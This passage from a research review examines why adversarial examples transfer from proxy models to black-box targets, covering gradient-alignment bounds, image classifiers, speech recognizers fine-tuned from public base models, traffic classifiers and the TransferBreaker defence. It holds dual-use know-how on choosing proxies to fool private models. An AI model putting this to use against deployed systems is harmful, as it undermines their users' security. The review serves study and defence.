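When the cosine is 0.5 or less, the bound guarantees nothing, because a probability is never below zero anyway. The measured cosine of 0.141 is well below that, and it is an average, while the bound uses the lowest cosine on any input. Even the proxy that aligned best with the same ordinary target, which Zhang and colleagues had trained to transfer well, reached only 0.219. Yet attacks between the two ordinary architectures transferred 42%, 71% and 91% of the time at three increasing budgets. Those attacks limited the change to each pixel rather than the total length of the change, so the figures do not correspond exactly, but the gap between the guarantee and the measured transfer rates is far too large for that to explain.

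The bound is loose even under the ideal conditions of the table. Under those conditions, any movement along the target's gradient is enough to fool the target, so an attack with any positive cosine would transfer every time. For proxy B, the lower bound is 37%, while the true transfer rate would be 100%.

The bound also doesn't show how far each proxy's actual transfer rate will exceed the guaranteed minimum. If one proxy has a guaranteed rate of 10% and an actual rate of 80%, while another has a guaranteed rate of 30% and an actual rate of 40%, the proxy with the higher guarantee is the worse choice. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks against Latent Diffusion Model* (2024), a paper on attacks against image generators, cites the bound as a reason to prefer smooth proxies to sharp ones. A higher minimum doesn't establish that smoother proxies transfer better, though they may well do so.

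Yang and colleagues also proved an upper bound for small budgets, which makes the role of smoothness less straightforward:

P(transfer) ≤ (average loss of the proxy + average loss of the target) / (m − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²).

Here m is the lowest loss that either model gives to a wrong answer on an ordinary input, B is the greatest length of either model's gradient, and S is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients. As the models become smoother, β falls, the denominator grows and the maximum transfer rate goes down. Smoothness also raises the minimum, so it narrows the range of possible transfer rates and makes alignment a better guide to the true rate. Yang and colleagues used this for defence by training groups of smooth models with nearly perpendicular gradients, so that an attack on one would seldom fool the others.

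Accuracy has a similar double effect. Lower error rates raise the minimum transferability, but a lower average loss reduces the maximum, because small perturbations can't easily change the answers of two models that are confidently right.

### Where accuracy, shared data and smoothness fit in

The error-rate term gives only weak support to the view that accurate models make better proxies. In the speech results, a slightly less accurate proxy did far worse. Word errors and classification errors differ, but a term that rises only one point for each point of error could hardly account for such a large drop. If lower accuracy caused the drop, it probably did so by worsening alignment.

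Another theorem by Yang and colleagues supports accuracy more directly. Two accurate classifiers agree on nearly all ordinary inputs. If the altered inputs are distributed much like ordinary ones, the classifiers should agree on those too, so an attack that fools one should fool the other. For models that choose between two answers, the chance that the attack fails on the target is at most δ + 2e + ρ, where δ is now the chance that it fails on the proxy, e is the higher of the two models' error rates, and ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how much the distribution of altered inputs differs from that of ordinary ones. With δ = 1%, e = 2% and ρ = 5%, the attack works on the target at least 90% of the time.

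However, ρ cannot be small for a typical adversarial example. The proxy is wrong on at most 2% of ordinary inputs and on at least 99% of the altered ones. If a person would still give each altered input its original label, that difference in error rates alone makes ρ at least 97%. The theorem then limits the chance of failure to 102%, which is no limit. The theorem is informative only when the altered inputs resemble ordinary members of another class.

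Shared training data corresponds to alignment, the term with the clearest effect in both the formula and the bound. Neither includes the training data itself, but Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that if the proxy's training data differs enough from the target's, the average cosine between the two models' gradients is likely to fall. This is reasonable, but it needs experimental evidence.

Simple and mildly robust models tend to have smooth loss surfaces. Zhang and colleagues argue that a smoother surface has fewer and broader peaks within the attacker's reach, which should also reduce the variability that Demontis and colleagues describe. Adversarial training smooths the loss as a side effect, because it adds a penalty for how much the loss can rise near each training example. If the loss is at a local minimum there, its slope is zero, and the rise is roughly half the curvature times the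 square of the training perturbation's length. Reducing the penalty therefore means flattening the loss, and larger training perturbations flatten it more.

Adversarial training also moves the proxy's training data further from the ordinary data that the target presumably learned from, which worsens alignment if the hypothesis about shared data is right. A small amount of adversarial training could then improve a proxy and a large amount could make it worse, but the theory does not predict where the effect reverses.

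## The case that accurate models make better proxies

A simple argument suggests that a proxy's accuracy should matter a great deal, although the theory gives it only a small direct role. To classify most pictures correctly, a network must rely on patterns that distinguish ships from lorries or cats from dogs. There may not be many such patterns, so two accurate networks probably rely on a lot of the same ones, even if different people designed and trained them. An attack that disrupts those patterns in one network should then disrupt them in the other. A poor classifier can be wrong in many ways, so its gradient partly reflects its own mistakes. An attacker who follows that gradient uses some of the perturbation budget on weaknesses that other models don't share.

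The shared patterns can be ones that people don't use. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, found that speech recognizers depend on faint components of sound that listeners hardly notice, and suggested that these components are crucial to the recognizers' accuracy. If so, training for accuracy pushes models from different developers to rely on the same fragile cues, and the models may share more weaknesses as they become more accurate.

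### Accurate and inaccurate image classifiers

In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tested whether accurate models make better proxies on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used many public classifiers as proxies to attack a network from the VGG family, and left out other VGG networks so that similarity of design would not decide the result. The best proxies had both low error rates and few parameters. Proxies with high error rates did much worse, as did those with a very large number of parameters. The results were similar for other targets.

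Wu and colleagues used only photographs that all the models classified correctly, so the error-rate penalty in the lower bound could not have caused this result. The attacks from inaccurate proxies must themselves have been worse.

A smaller experiment shows how large the difference can be. It used LeNet, an early and simple network, and the more modern ResNet-20 and DenseNet, with CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour pictures in ten categories. The table gives success rates for an untargeted attack with many steps.

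| Proxy | Proxy's accuracy | Against LeNet | Against ResNet-20 | Against DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 76.9% | – | 30.8% | 30.6% |
| ResNet-20 | 92.4% | 24.9% | – | 85.9% |
| DenseNet | 94.2% | 25.9% | 92.9% | – |

Wu and colleagues think LeNet's low accuracy probably explains why it is such a weak proxy. They also tried averaging the proxy's gradient over many slightly noisy copies of each picture, which removes small local bumps in the loss. Attacks between the two accurate networks improved to 97.6% and 99.0%, but LeNet's stayed below 32%. This fits the argument quite well, because averaging should have helped if LeNet's gradient had been a good direction obscured by noise. The direction itself was probably wrong for the other networks.

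However, the accurate proxies' attacks on LeNet also failed. LeNet misclassifies 23.1% of ordinary pictures, and if the test set included those, the attacks raised its error rate by only two or three percentage points. The results seem to reflect a mismatch between LeNet and the other two models more than a general advantage of accurate proxies. That mismatch could come from LeNet's accuracy, its design or both. Under either explanation, an attacker targeting a good commercial model would want an accurate proxy, but for different reasons.

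### Among accurate models, smaller ones transferred better

In the ImageNet plot, both the error rate and the number of parameters mattered. Wu and colleagues concluded that the best proxies combine high accuracy with low capacity. Capacity is the range of functions a network can represent, and researchers often estimate it from the number of parameters or layers. A high-capacity network can still be inaccurate, for example because of poor training.

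Two further experiments support the claim about capacity. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues compared ResNets with 20, 44 and 56 layers, whose accuracies were 92.4%, 93.7% and 93.8%. With DenseNet as the target and a one-step attack, the success rates were 71.6%, 65.8% and 40.3%, so transfer got worse as the proxies became deeper and more accurate. The pattern was less regular against other targets. For example, against the 20-layer network, the 56-layer proxy did very slightly better than the 44-layer one. Wu and colleagues trained only one network of each depth, so some of the difference may be luck.

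On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the paper used plain networks with two, four or eight hidden layers as proxies to attack a network without hidden layers. The attacks succeeded 52.9%, 47.3% and 31.2% of the time, again falling as the proxy got deeper. The network without hidden layers was the best proxy, with success rates of 63 to 64% against the others. The paper reports more than 98% accuracy for all its MNIST networks, but this is hard to believe for the one without hidden layers, because it is a linear classifier, and those usually get only about 92% of MNIST digits right. If its accuracy was lower than reported, the best proxy in the experiment was also the least accurate.

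The same trade-off appears between two public ImageNet models from the same family. ResNet-101 is deeper and more accurate than ResNet-18, but attacks from ResNet-18 did better against three of the four targets they shared. Against one VGG network, attacks from ResNet-18 succeeded 58.0% of the time and those from ResNet-101 41.6%.

DenseNet-121 has over a hundred layers but fewer parameters than ResNet-18, and with the multi-step attack it was the better proxy against all four targets they shared. The number of parameters, not the number of layers, explains this result, so depth itself is not necessarily harmful. Wu and colleagues could not fully explain why larger networks transfer worse. They also measured capacity by parameters in one experiment and by layers in the others, which makes it harder to say what an attacker should minimize.

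Architecture had a larger effect than either accuracy or size. Attacks between two VGG networks succeeded about 91% of the time, while no attack from another family on those same networks exceeded 58.7%. The results also depended heavily on direction. DenseNet-121 fooled one of the VGG networks on 58.7% of images, but attacks the other way succeeded on only 15.9%. (The paper's text compares 58.7% with 19.1%, which is the result for a different, one-step attack.)

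This asymmetry is a problem for the simplest version of the argument. If attacks transfer because two accurate models have nearly the same boundaries between categories, they should transfer about equally well in both directions, since similarity is symmetric. Wu and colleagues make this point. Some of the asymmetry could arise because one target is easier to fool than the other. But the VGG networks were also poor proxies for every ResNet and DenseNet in the experiment, so they seem to have a weakness as proxies that similarity to the target can't explain.

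### The recognizer that was hardest to fool

Speech researchers had already reported an advantage for strong proxies before the experiments on Wav2Vec2, but they used "strong" differently, to mean harder to attack. Abdullah and colleagues attacked five recognizers with recordings of the 1,000 most common English words. Their untargeted attack removes faint parts of the sound until the recognizer writes the wrong word. It uses no gradients, only a few queries to the proxy. A recognizer counts as "harder" if the attacker has to distort the recording more to cause a mistake.

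Two of the recognizers were Google services, one for clean speech and one for telephone calls. The others were Facebook's Wit; Deep Speech 1, an open neural network; and CMU Sphinx, an older, mainly statistical system. These are the estimated transfer rates.

| Proxy | Google (phone) | Sphinx | Google (clean) | Wit | Deep Speech 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (phone) | – | 42% | 78% | 83% | 87% |
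| Sphinx | 21% | – | 74% | 81% | 80% |
| Google (clean) | 13% | 22% | – | 65% | 70% |
| Wit | 6% | 14% | 10% | – | 52% |
| Deep Speech 1 | 3% | 12% | 7% | 31% | – |

Google's telephone model was the hardest to fool, and audio built against it had at least a 42% chance of transferring to any of the other models. Audio built against Deep Speech 1, the easiest to fool, had at most a 31% chance.

Abdullah and colleagues estimated these figures from distortion scores rather than by playing each recording to the second recognizer. They calculated the average distortion needed to fool the target, then counted how many of the recordings built against the proxy had at least that much. Suppose five recordings built against recognizer A have distortions of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, an average of 4, and five built against recognizer B have distortions of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4, an average of 2. Four of the recordings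 built against A reach B's average, so the estimated transfer rate from A to B is 80%. Only one of those built against B reaches A's average, so the estimated rate from B to A is 20%.

A recognizer that is hard to fool will nearly always score well as a proxy under this method, because fooling it takes more distortion and more distortion raises the score. The harder proxies in effect had a larger perturbation budget, whereas all proxies in the image experiments had the same one. An attacker might still find the result useful, since people could understand the distorted speech, but it doesn't show that harder recognizers produce a better attack direction. The theory of gradient alignment doesn't apply either, because the method uses no gradients.

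The recognizer that was hardest to fool was not necessarily the most accurate. Abdullah and colleagues attribute the telephone model's resistance to its training on noisy calls, which they compare to a rudimentary form of adversarial training. Sphinx used much older technology than Google's clean-speech model but was a better proxy against every target they shared. The study therefore supports using proxies that resist distortion more than it supports using accurate ones.

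### Capacity without extra accuracy

More recent evidence comes from network security, where classifiers predict which application an encrypted connection belongs to from the sizes, directions and timing of its first packets. In *NetGuise*, Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026) trained a system to disguise one application's traffic as another's by padding and delaying packets. They trained it on one of two proxies, FastFlow or UniNet, and tested it on four separately trained targets.

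UniNet was consistently the better proxy. On video-streaming traffic, the disguise made one target choose the attacker's intended application 84.2% of the time with UniNet as the proxy and 72.6% with FastFlow. In both cases the attacker had the advantage of seeing all of the first 30 packets before changing any of them.

Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy call UniNet the higher-capacity proxy and also the strongest classifier they tested. But across three datasets, it averaged 96.50% accuracy on ordinary traffic, only slightly above FastFlow's 96.35%. In a separate test, apparently on the same video traffic and with 30 packets, UniNet was less accurate, at 97.19% against FastFlow's 98.67%. These small and inconsistent differences in accuracy can hardly explain UniNet's advantage of nearly 12 percentage points as a proxy.

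If capacity explains the difference, its effect is the opposite of that in the image experiments, where larger networks were worse proxies. But the two traffic classifiers also differ in design. FastFlow is an LSTM, while UniNet is a Transformer, which can relate distant packets directly. According to *NetGuise*, attacks built on FastFlow disrupt only local patterns and therefore fail against classifiers that use the wider context. That is plausible for some targets, but the target for the 84.2% and 72.6% figures is a simple statistical classifier that itself uses short patterns of packet lengths and directions. Two proxies are too few to tell whether capacity, architecture or something else made the difference.

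### Models that generalize well and transfer badly

The most serious objection to the case for accuracy comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained proxies with data augmentation. This standard technique adds variety to the training examples to help a model cope with new inputs. Cutout blanks out part of a picture, Mixup blends two pictures and their labels, and CutMix pastes a piece of one picture into another and mixes the labels in proportion. Label smoothing leaves the picture unchanged but makes its label less certain.

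Most of these methods made the proxies much worse, though they should have helped if models that generalize well made good proxies. The table gives success rates for an untargeted attack on CIFAR-10 at the middle of three budgets, with the strongest version of each augmentation. The proxy always had the same architecture, and each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Proxy's training | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 |
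|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.9% | 71.4% | 80.1% | 93.0% |
| Cutout | 63.9% | 53.1% | 64.1% | 80.4% |
| Label smoothing | 50.7% | 46.8% | 50.6% | 63.4% |
| Mixup | 31.3% | 27.6% | 34.5% | 40.7% |
| CutMix | 19.5% | 15.7% | 18.7% | 22.6% |

CutMix reduced the success rate by about three quarters against every target. Even its mildest version lowered the rate against DenseNet-121 from 93.0% to 62.8%. On a ten-category subset of ImageNet, with different proxies and the largest budget, strong CutMix lowered the rate against DenseNet-121 from 81.4% to 18.3%.

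Zhang and colleagues conclude that the augmentations with the best generalization produced the worst proxies. They use "generalization" to mean a small gap between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on new data, not high accuracy. A model that gets 91% of its training pictures and 90% of new ones right has a smaller gap than one that gets 100% and 95%, but the second is more accurate. The finding directly contradicts the claim that a small gap makes a good proxy. It contradicts the claim that accurate models make better proxies only to the extent that the augmented models were also more accurate.

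Still, the result weakens the argument for accuracy. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the proxies' gradients aligned with those of an ordinary VGG16 target. The average cosine similarity was 0.141 for ordinary proxies and 0.103 with Cutout, but only 0.035 to 0.047 with the other three methods. Evidently, two models can both learn a task well and have almost unrelated gradients. There seem to be more ways for a model to be right, or at least for its loss to change around a right answer, than the argument for accuracy requires.

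### Accuracy as a threshold

A defender of accurate proxies can reply that a proxy has to learn the task well enough for its gradient to reflect the task at all. Above that threshold, on this view, further accuracy makes little difference, and other properties decide how well attacks transfer. Zhang and colleagues took roughly this approach when they kept all the proxies they trained with gradient regularization above 90% accuracy and then studied smoothness and gradient alignment.

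Their correlations fit this view. They calculated how strongly various properties of the proxy correlated with attack success for eight targets at three budgets each. The correlation for accuracy ranged from −0.26 to +0.29, so accuracy alone explained at most about 8% of the variation in success. The correlation for gradient alignment ranged from 0.59 to 0.92. Adding both accuracy and the chance of fooling the proxy to smoothness and alignment explained at most another five percentage points.

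The correlation also changed sign with the perturbation budget. More accurate proxies did slightly better against all eight targets at the smallest budget and slightly worse against all eight at the largest. This is probably because smoothness matters more at larger budgets, and the training methods that make a model smoother often make it somewhat less accurate.

But these correlations can't show that a threshold exists. If nearly all the proxies in a study are accurate, the results will look much the same whether accuracy stops mattering above some level or never mattered. The evidence for a threshold has to come from inaccurate proxies, and the main example is LeNet. It was a weak proxy at 76.9% accuracy, while the networks above 92% were strong ones. That would put the threshold for CIFAR-10 between those figures, but LeNet may have been weak because of its old design instead. A cleaner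 test would stop training one architecture at different points.

A sensible accuracy threshold for proxies would be relative to what good models achieve on the same task, rather than a fixed percentage. ResNet-18 was a good proxy even though it classifies only about 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly, which is lower than LeNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10. ImageNet has a hundred times as many categories, so 70% is much harder to reach there.

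A proxy that passes the threshold can still transfer poorly. The strong CutMix proxies had success rates of 16 to 23%, lower than LeNet's 31%. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different targets and Zhang and colleagues allowed slightly smaller perturbations, but CutMix, which improves generalization, clearly didn't produce a safer choice of proxy than the outdated LeNet. The ResNets with 44 and 56 layers had almost identical accuracies, 93.7% and 93.8%, but their success rates against DenseNet differed by 25 percentage points.

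Speech recognition fits the threshold view least well. In the experiment that varied the hours of fine-tuning, attack success dropped sharply between two usable recognizers. An accuracy threshold could explain this only if it excluded a recognizer with a 6% error rate. The Wav2Vec2 network without fine-tuning would fail any accuracy threshold, yet it was an excellent proxy for the recognizers built on it.

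## The case that shared data and a shared base model make better proxies

If a network that cannot transcribe anything can be an excellent proxy for the recognizers built on it, the relationship between two models may matter more than how well either performs. On this view, an attack transfers when the proxy and the target have learned the same features, or patterns in the input that they respond to. Training data and starting weights largely determine which features a model learns, so an attacker should prefer a proxy that shares these with the target, even when another model performs better.

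Discussions of transfer often merge three ways in which models can be related. The models may have learned from the same data. They may have started from the same weights, as when two companies fine-tune one public base model. Or their developers may have used the same training method, such as self-supervised pretraining, with different data and different initial weights. Two models fine-tuned from one base model share all three until fine-tuning begins, so if an attack transfers between them, we can't tell which one was responsible. The difference matters to an attacker, who can download a public base model and copy a published training method, but can seldom get a company's private recordings.

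### Useful patterns that people don't see

The best-known reason to expect shared data to matter comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data, not just the flaws of one network. In their terms, a feature is any function f that turns an input into a number. For a task with two classes, write the label y as +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does so after an attacker has made the most damaging change δ that the budget allows:

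- useful: the average of y · f(x) is above zero
- robust: the average of the lowest y · f(x + δ) is above zero

Suppose +1 means dog and −1 means cat. The shape of the ears scores 0.8 on average, and a faint texture in the fur scores 0.5. If an attacker can lower the first score by 0.3 and the second by 0.9, they become 0.5 and −0.4. The ear shape still indicates the right animal, but the texture now indicates the wrong one, although a person would notice no change. The texture is a useful, non-robust feature. Ordinary training does not penalize a network for using it, because training favors features only for how well they predict the label.

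To test whether networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. For example, they altered a picture of a dog slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat, then labeled it "cat". They did this for every picture, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on ordinary pictures with the correct labels. They chose the new labels at random in one version and by a fixed rule in another, such as turning every dog into a cat. The table gives the new network's accuracy.

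| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Assigning labels by a fixed rule gives the lowest scores but the most convincing evidence. With random labels, a little visible information might leak into the altered pictures and help the new network. Under the fixed rule, visible features are consistently paired with the wrong label, so a network that relied on ears and tails would score below the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10. The new network beat chance, so it must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned also applied to ordinary pictures.

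Attacks may transfer because two networks that learn from similar data will probably pick up some of the same fragile features, so a perturbation that reverses those features will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues checked this by training five architectures on pictures altered to fool one ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from those pictures were also fooled most often by attacks built on the ResNet-50. Five architectures is a small sample, and the explanation doesn't cover every adversarial example. As Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that exploit no useful feature. Those perturbations didn't transfer, and a network couldn't learn the task from them, so they don't contradict this explanation of transfer.

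On this account, an attacker needs data similar to the target's but not the same examples, because separate samples of the same kind of data should contain the same features. The account also gives some support for choosing accurate proxies, since non-robust features are useful by definition. But accurate models may rely on different sets of useful features, as the image classifiers trained with CutMix perhaps did.

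### Does pretraining make recognizers more alike?

Olivier and colleagues used this account to explain why targeted attacks transferred between recognizers with self-supervised pretraining and hardly at all between others. Training is partly random, so two models never learn exactly the same features. Olivier and colleagues argue that a more precise target requires more overlap between the models' features, because the attacker has to control more of them at once. An attack on CIFAR-10 has ten possible answers to aim for, whereas a vocabulary of 170,000 English words allows about 10²⁶ five-word sequences.

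They tested this part of the argument by making one attack harder and another easier. The harder attack had to make an image classifier's top k answers appear in a chosen order. It still worked on the proxy more than 95% of the time, but as k increased, its transfer rate fell from above 30% when only the top answer counted to about 10%, roughly what they expected from chance. The easier attack, on speech recognizers, only had to add the word "But" to the start of an otherwise unchanged transcript. It transferred 18% of the time on average among five small recognizers trained on LibriSpeech.

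Speech is highly redundant, and people can follow it even when a filter has removed most of its frequencies. A speech recognition network trained only to transcribe can therefore succeed with a fraction of the available features, and two such networks may learn different ones. Self-supervised pretraining sets a harder task, predicting hidden parts of the sound itself. Olivier and colleagues suggest that this pushes a network to learn as many features as it can, and that two pretrained networks therefore share many more of them.

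This is plausible, but they did not measure the overlap, which they thought would be difficult. Their experiments support the claim that precise goals are harder to transfer, but not the claim that pretraining makes models more alike. Their attack also did far worse on the two recognizers with different pretraining data, whereas the choice of recordings would hardly matter if pretraining made every network learn nearly everything in speech. Pretraining may increase the overlap mainly among models that learned from similar speech.

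### Earlier tests on image classifiers

An attacker without the target's data can try to make a proxy resemble the target by training it on the target's answers. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) first showed that this worked against a neural network hosted by someone else. Their target was a handwritten-digit classifier with 94.97% accuracy, trained by the online service MetaMind. They collected a small set of digits, generated variations, had the target label them, and trained a proxy on those labels. The proxy therefore shared neither the target's training examples nor its weights.

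One proxy started from 150 digits in MNIST's test set. It was 81.2% accurate, and its attacks fooled the target 84.24% of the time. The other started from 100 digits that Papernot and colleagues had drawn on a laptop's trackpad. It was 67.0% accurate, but its attacks succeeded 78.72% of the time. In a test on traffic signs, a proxy with 60.1% accuracy did about as well as two with 71.4%, or better. Papernot and colleagues concluded that a proxy's accuracy did not correlate strongly with transfer. A follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), extended the method to other kinds of classifier and used simpler proxies.

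However, in another of their experiments, more accurate proxies tended to transfer better. They trained nine proxies of different designs to imitate one digit classifier, with accuracies from 69.0% to 82.8% and transfer rates from 43.5% to 75.7%. The correlation works out at about 0.88, or 0.81 without the proxy that copied the target's design. This is not clear evidence for accuracy, because when a proxy learns from the answers of an accurate target, getting digits right and agreeing with the target are nearly the same thing. The more accurate proxies may have transferred better because they were better imitations.

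In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when an attacker has to guess how the target model was made. DUMB stands for dataset source, model architecture and balance, which is the proportion of training examples in each class. They collected photographs from Bing and Google for three tasks: telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. They trained 72 networks, using three architectures and four class balances, and ran about 13,000 tests. The attacker's model could match the target or differ from it on each of the three factors, which gave eight combinations. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) has since applied four of these to detectors of manipulated video and images.

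A mismatch in architecture weakened the attacks most. They worked best when the proxy and target had the same architecture, whether or not their photographs came from the same search engine, and nearly failed when the architectures differed. Alecci and colleagues also tried simple edits that need no proxy, such as blurring a photograph or covering part of it with a black square. These beat the gradient attacks in about a quarter of comparisons, mostly when the architectures differed.

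This is weak evidence against the importance of shared data, because the two sources weren't very different. Both supplied ordinary web photographs of the same subjects, and the same team removed the unsuitable ones. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, such collections should contain much the same features. Alecci and colleagues' test of data sources also compared attacks from Bing-trained proxies on Google-trained targets with attacks in the other direction. The proxy and target have different sources in both cases, so the test can show that one direction is easier but not how much a mismatch reduces transfer.

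Shared starting weights may also explain part of the result for architecture. Alecci and colleagues describe their three architectures as models for fine-tuning, so all the networks of one architecture probably started from the same public pretrained network. If so, an attacker who chose the target's architecture also had its base model, and the effects of the two cannot be separated in this study.

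Class balance also had a large effect, though perhaps not because the proxy's balance differed from the target's. When men made up only 20% of a target's training examples, attacks on pictures of men worked well regardless of the proxy's balance, while attacks on pictures of women were difficult. Such a target may be biased toward the label "woman".

### Data, method and starting weights in speech recognizers

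The table shows a better comparison from Olivier and colleagues, who used five proxies to attack the same two targets, a Wav2Vec2 Base and a Wav2Vec2 Large. Both targets were trained on LibriSpeech's 960 hours, first without transcripts and then with them. The attacks were targeted, and the success rate is the share of characters that match the attacker's chosen text, so anything below about 20% is a failure.

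| Proxy | Recordings used in pretraining | Proxy's WER on ordinary speech | Against Wav2Vec2 Base | Against Wav2Vec2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 Base, 10 hours of fine-tuning | LibriSpeech | 11.1% | 64.1% | 13.5% |
| Wav2Vec2 Base, 1 hour of fine-tuning | LibriSpeech | 24.5% | 53.4% | 8.3% |
| HuBERT Large | 60,000 hours of audiobooks | 1.9% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Wav2Vec2 Large | 60,000 hours of audiobooks | 2.0% | 44.7% | 37.3% |
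| Data2Vec Large | LibriSpeech | 1.9% | 24.9% | 20.9% |

The first two proxies started from the same weights as the Base target and did well against it. They failed against the Large target, although it had learned from the same recordings by the same method. HuBERT Large did equally well against both targets, so the Large target isn't simply harder to fool. The shared starting weights are therefore the most likely explanation. They also made up for a lot of inaccuracy. The recognizer with one hour of fine-tuning made far more mistakes than HuBERT Large but was nearly as good a proxy for the Base target.

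Identical pretraining data helped much less. Data2Vec Large was pretrained on the same recordings as both targets and was as accurate as HuBERT Large, but it was by far the weakest of the three accurate proxies. HuBERT Large was the best of the three, even though its recordings and pretraining method differed from those of the targets. Olivier and colleagues found that it was also the best proxy overall by a large margin, so its success is probably due to something about HuBERT itself rather than its similarity to these targets.

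They also compared two Wav2Vec2 Large proxies that differed only in their pretraining recordings. Against Data2Vec models trained on LibriSpeech, the proxy trained on the same recordings scored 34.5% and 28.3%. The proxy trained on a larger set of similar recordings, 60,000 hours of audiobooks, did better, scoring 47.2% and 47.8%.

The kind of recording seems to matter. One of the two targets on which the 2022 attack scored about 20% had learned mostly from Common Voice, a collection of short recordings by volunteers. The low score on the other target, WavLM, is harder to explain, because its pretraining data included all 60,000 hours of audiobooks that the proxies had learned from, along with two other collections. The additional recordings may have changed which features WavLM relied on. Its pretraining also included removing noise from speech, which could have made it less sensitive to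 the perturbation.

### Private recognizers built on public models

The most extensive evidence about shared starting weights in speech comes from Nafez and colleagues, who in October 2026 tested how much protection a company gets by keeping its fine-tuned recognizer private. They took four public base models: two versions of Whisper, a multilingual Wav2Vec2, and MMS, which recognizes more than 1,000 languages. They fine-tuned each one separately on about 30 hours of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, producing twelve "private" recognizers. They then built untargeted attacks using only the base models. The table gives word error rates averaged over the four recognizers in each language.

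| Language | Base model, ordinary speech | Private model, ordinary speech | Private model, attacked through the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 15.1% | 10.1% | 81.3% |
| Portuguese | 22.2% | 14.8% | 91.8% |
| Arabic | 36.2% | 24.3% | 104.6% |
| Average | 24.5% | 16.4% | 92.6% |

The base models were less accurate than their targets in every language, but the attacks still worked. In Arabic, where the base models got more than a third of the words wrong, the attack raised the private models' error rate by 80 points, compared with 71 in Polish. The transcripts could be fluent and completely wrong. One version of Whisper transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a credit for volunteer subtitlers.

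More fine-tuning provided little protection. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned two of the base models on up to 1,000 hours of speech from the Polish parliament. The recognizers steadily improved at ordinary transcription, but their word error rate under attack fell by only four or five percentage points between 30 and 1,000 hours of training, to about 82%.

The results for Whisper help separate the effect of shared starting weights from that of the training method. Whisper had no self-supervised pretraining, but attacks built on it raised the average WER of its fine-tuned versions to 93.4% for one model and 83.4% for the other. Self-supervised pretraining may help attacks transfer between separately trained recognizers, but an untargeted attack can transfer without it when the proxy and target share a base model.

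Nafez and colleagues show that attacks built on a less accurate proxy from the same family can make a private recognizer almost useless. They did not test an accurate proxy from a different family, so their results don't show which would work better. They also describe the attacks as nearly as effective as those of an attacker with full access. That may be right, but their main results don't include a full-access attack on the undefended private models. The closest comparison is with the base models, whose average WER under the same attacks was about 136%. Fine-tuning therefore seems to remove some of the weakness, but not enough to keep the private models usable under attack.

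The same risk exists outside speech. Mamede and colleagues found that shared pretraining strongly affected transfer between deepfake detectors, especially for one of their two attacks. They warn that a low transfer rate may reflect a poor match between proxy and target rather than a robust target. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) studies 352 image models built on 21 families of public pretrained networks, and treats knowledge of the base model as a middle ground between full access and none. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) describes the problem for public models that interpret EEG, the brain's electrical activity. Many private systems may use the same public model, so a weakness in it puts them all at risk.

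### Proxies that come closer to the target

Nafez and colleagues also developed a defence, TransferBreaker, which is a form of adversarial training aimed at the attacks an outsider is most likely to use. When fine-tuning the base model, the company mixes ordinary recordings with two kinds of attack, one built on the base model alone and one built on the base model and the private model together. A penalty keeps the private model's internal representation of an attacked recording close to the base model's representation of the clean one.

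Under attacks from the base model, the defence reduced the average WER from 92.6% to 27.8%, while standard adversarial training reduced it only to 42.8%. But the defence raised WER on ordinary speech from 16.4% to 18.9%, or about one more mistake in every 40 words. Standard adversarial training raised it more, to 20.3%. Training with the defence also took much longer. For one version of Whisper, each pass through the data took 5.2 hours instead of 25 minutes.

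An attacker who knows about the defence can fine-tune the base model in the same way and use the result as a proxy. Nafez and colleagues tested two such proxies. They fine-tuned one on audiobooks in the target's language and the other on the target's own training data. The second proxy also had the same base model, defence and settings as the target, so it differed only in the random seed. The table gives the defended target's WER under attack.

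| Proxy | Polish, Whisper-Medium | Polish, Wav2Vec2 | Portuguese, Whisper-Medium | Portuguese, Wav2Vec2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public base model | 24.2% | 24.8% | 21.7% | 32.7% |
| Defended proxy, other data | 44.1% | 40.7% | 44.7% | 48.9% |
| Defended proxy, same data | 48.6% | 45.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% |
| Target itself (full access) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 58.3% | 61.0% |

In every column, attacks become more effective as the proxy gets closer to the target. But the top-row figures are low because these targets were trained specifically to resist attacks from the base model. Without that defence, the same attack gave the Polish Whisper-Medium recognizer a WER of 86.7%, compared with 24.2% with it. The jump from 24.2% to 44.1% therefore mostly shows how an attacker can get around this defence, not that a public base model is a poor proxy for an ordinary fine-tuned recognizer.

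The comparison between the two defended proxies shows the effect of data more clearly, because both had the same base model and training procedure. Using the target's own data instead of audiobooks added 4.4 or 4.5 points in all four columns. Nafez and colleagues did not repeat their training runs to measure chance variation, but such a consistent difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference is small, however, compared with what an attacker gains from a shared base model when there is no defence. The closest proxy, which differed from the target only in its random seed, was still about eight or nine points short of full access.

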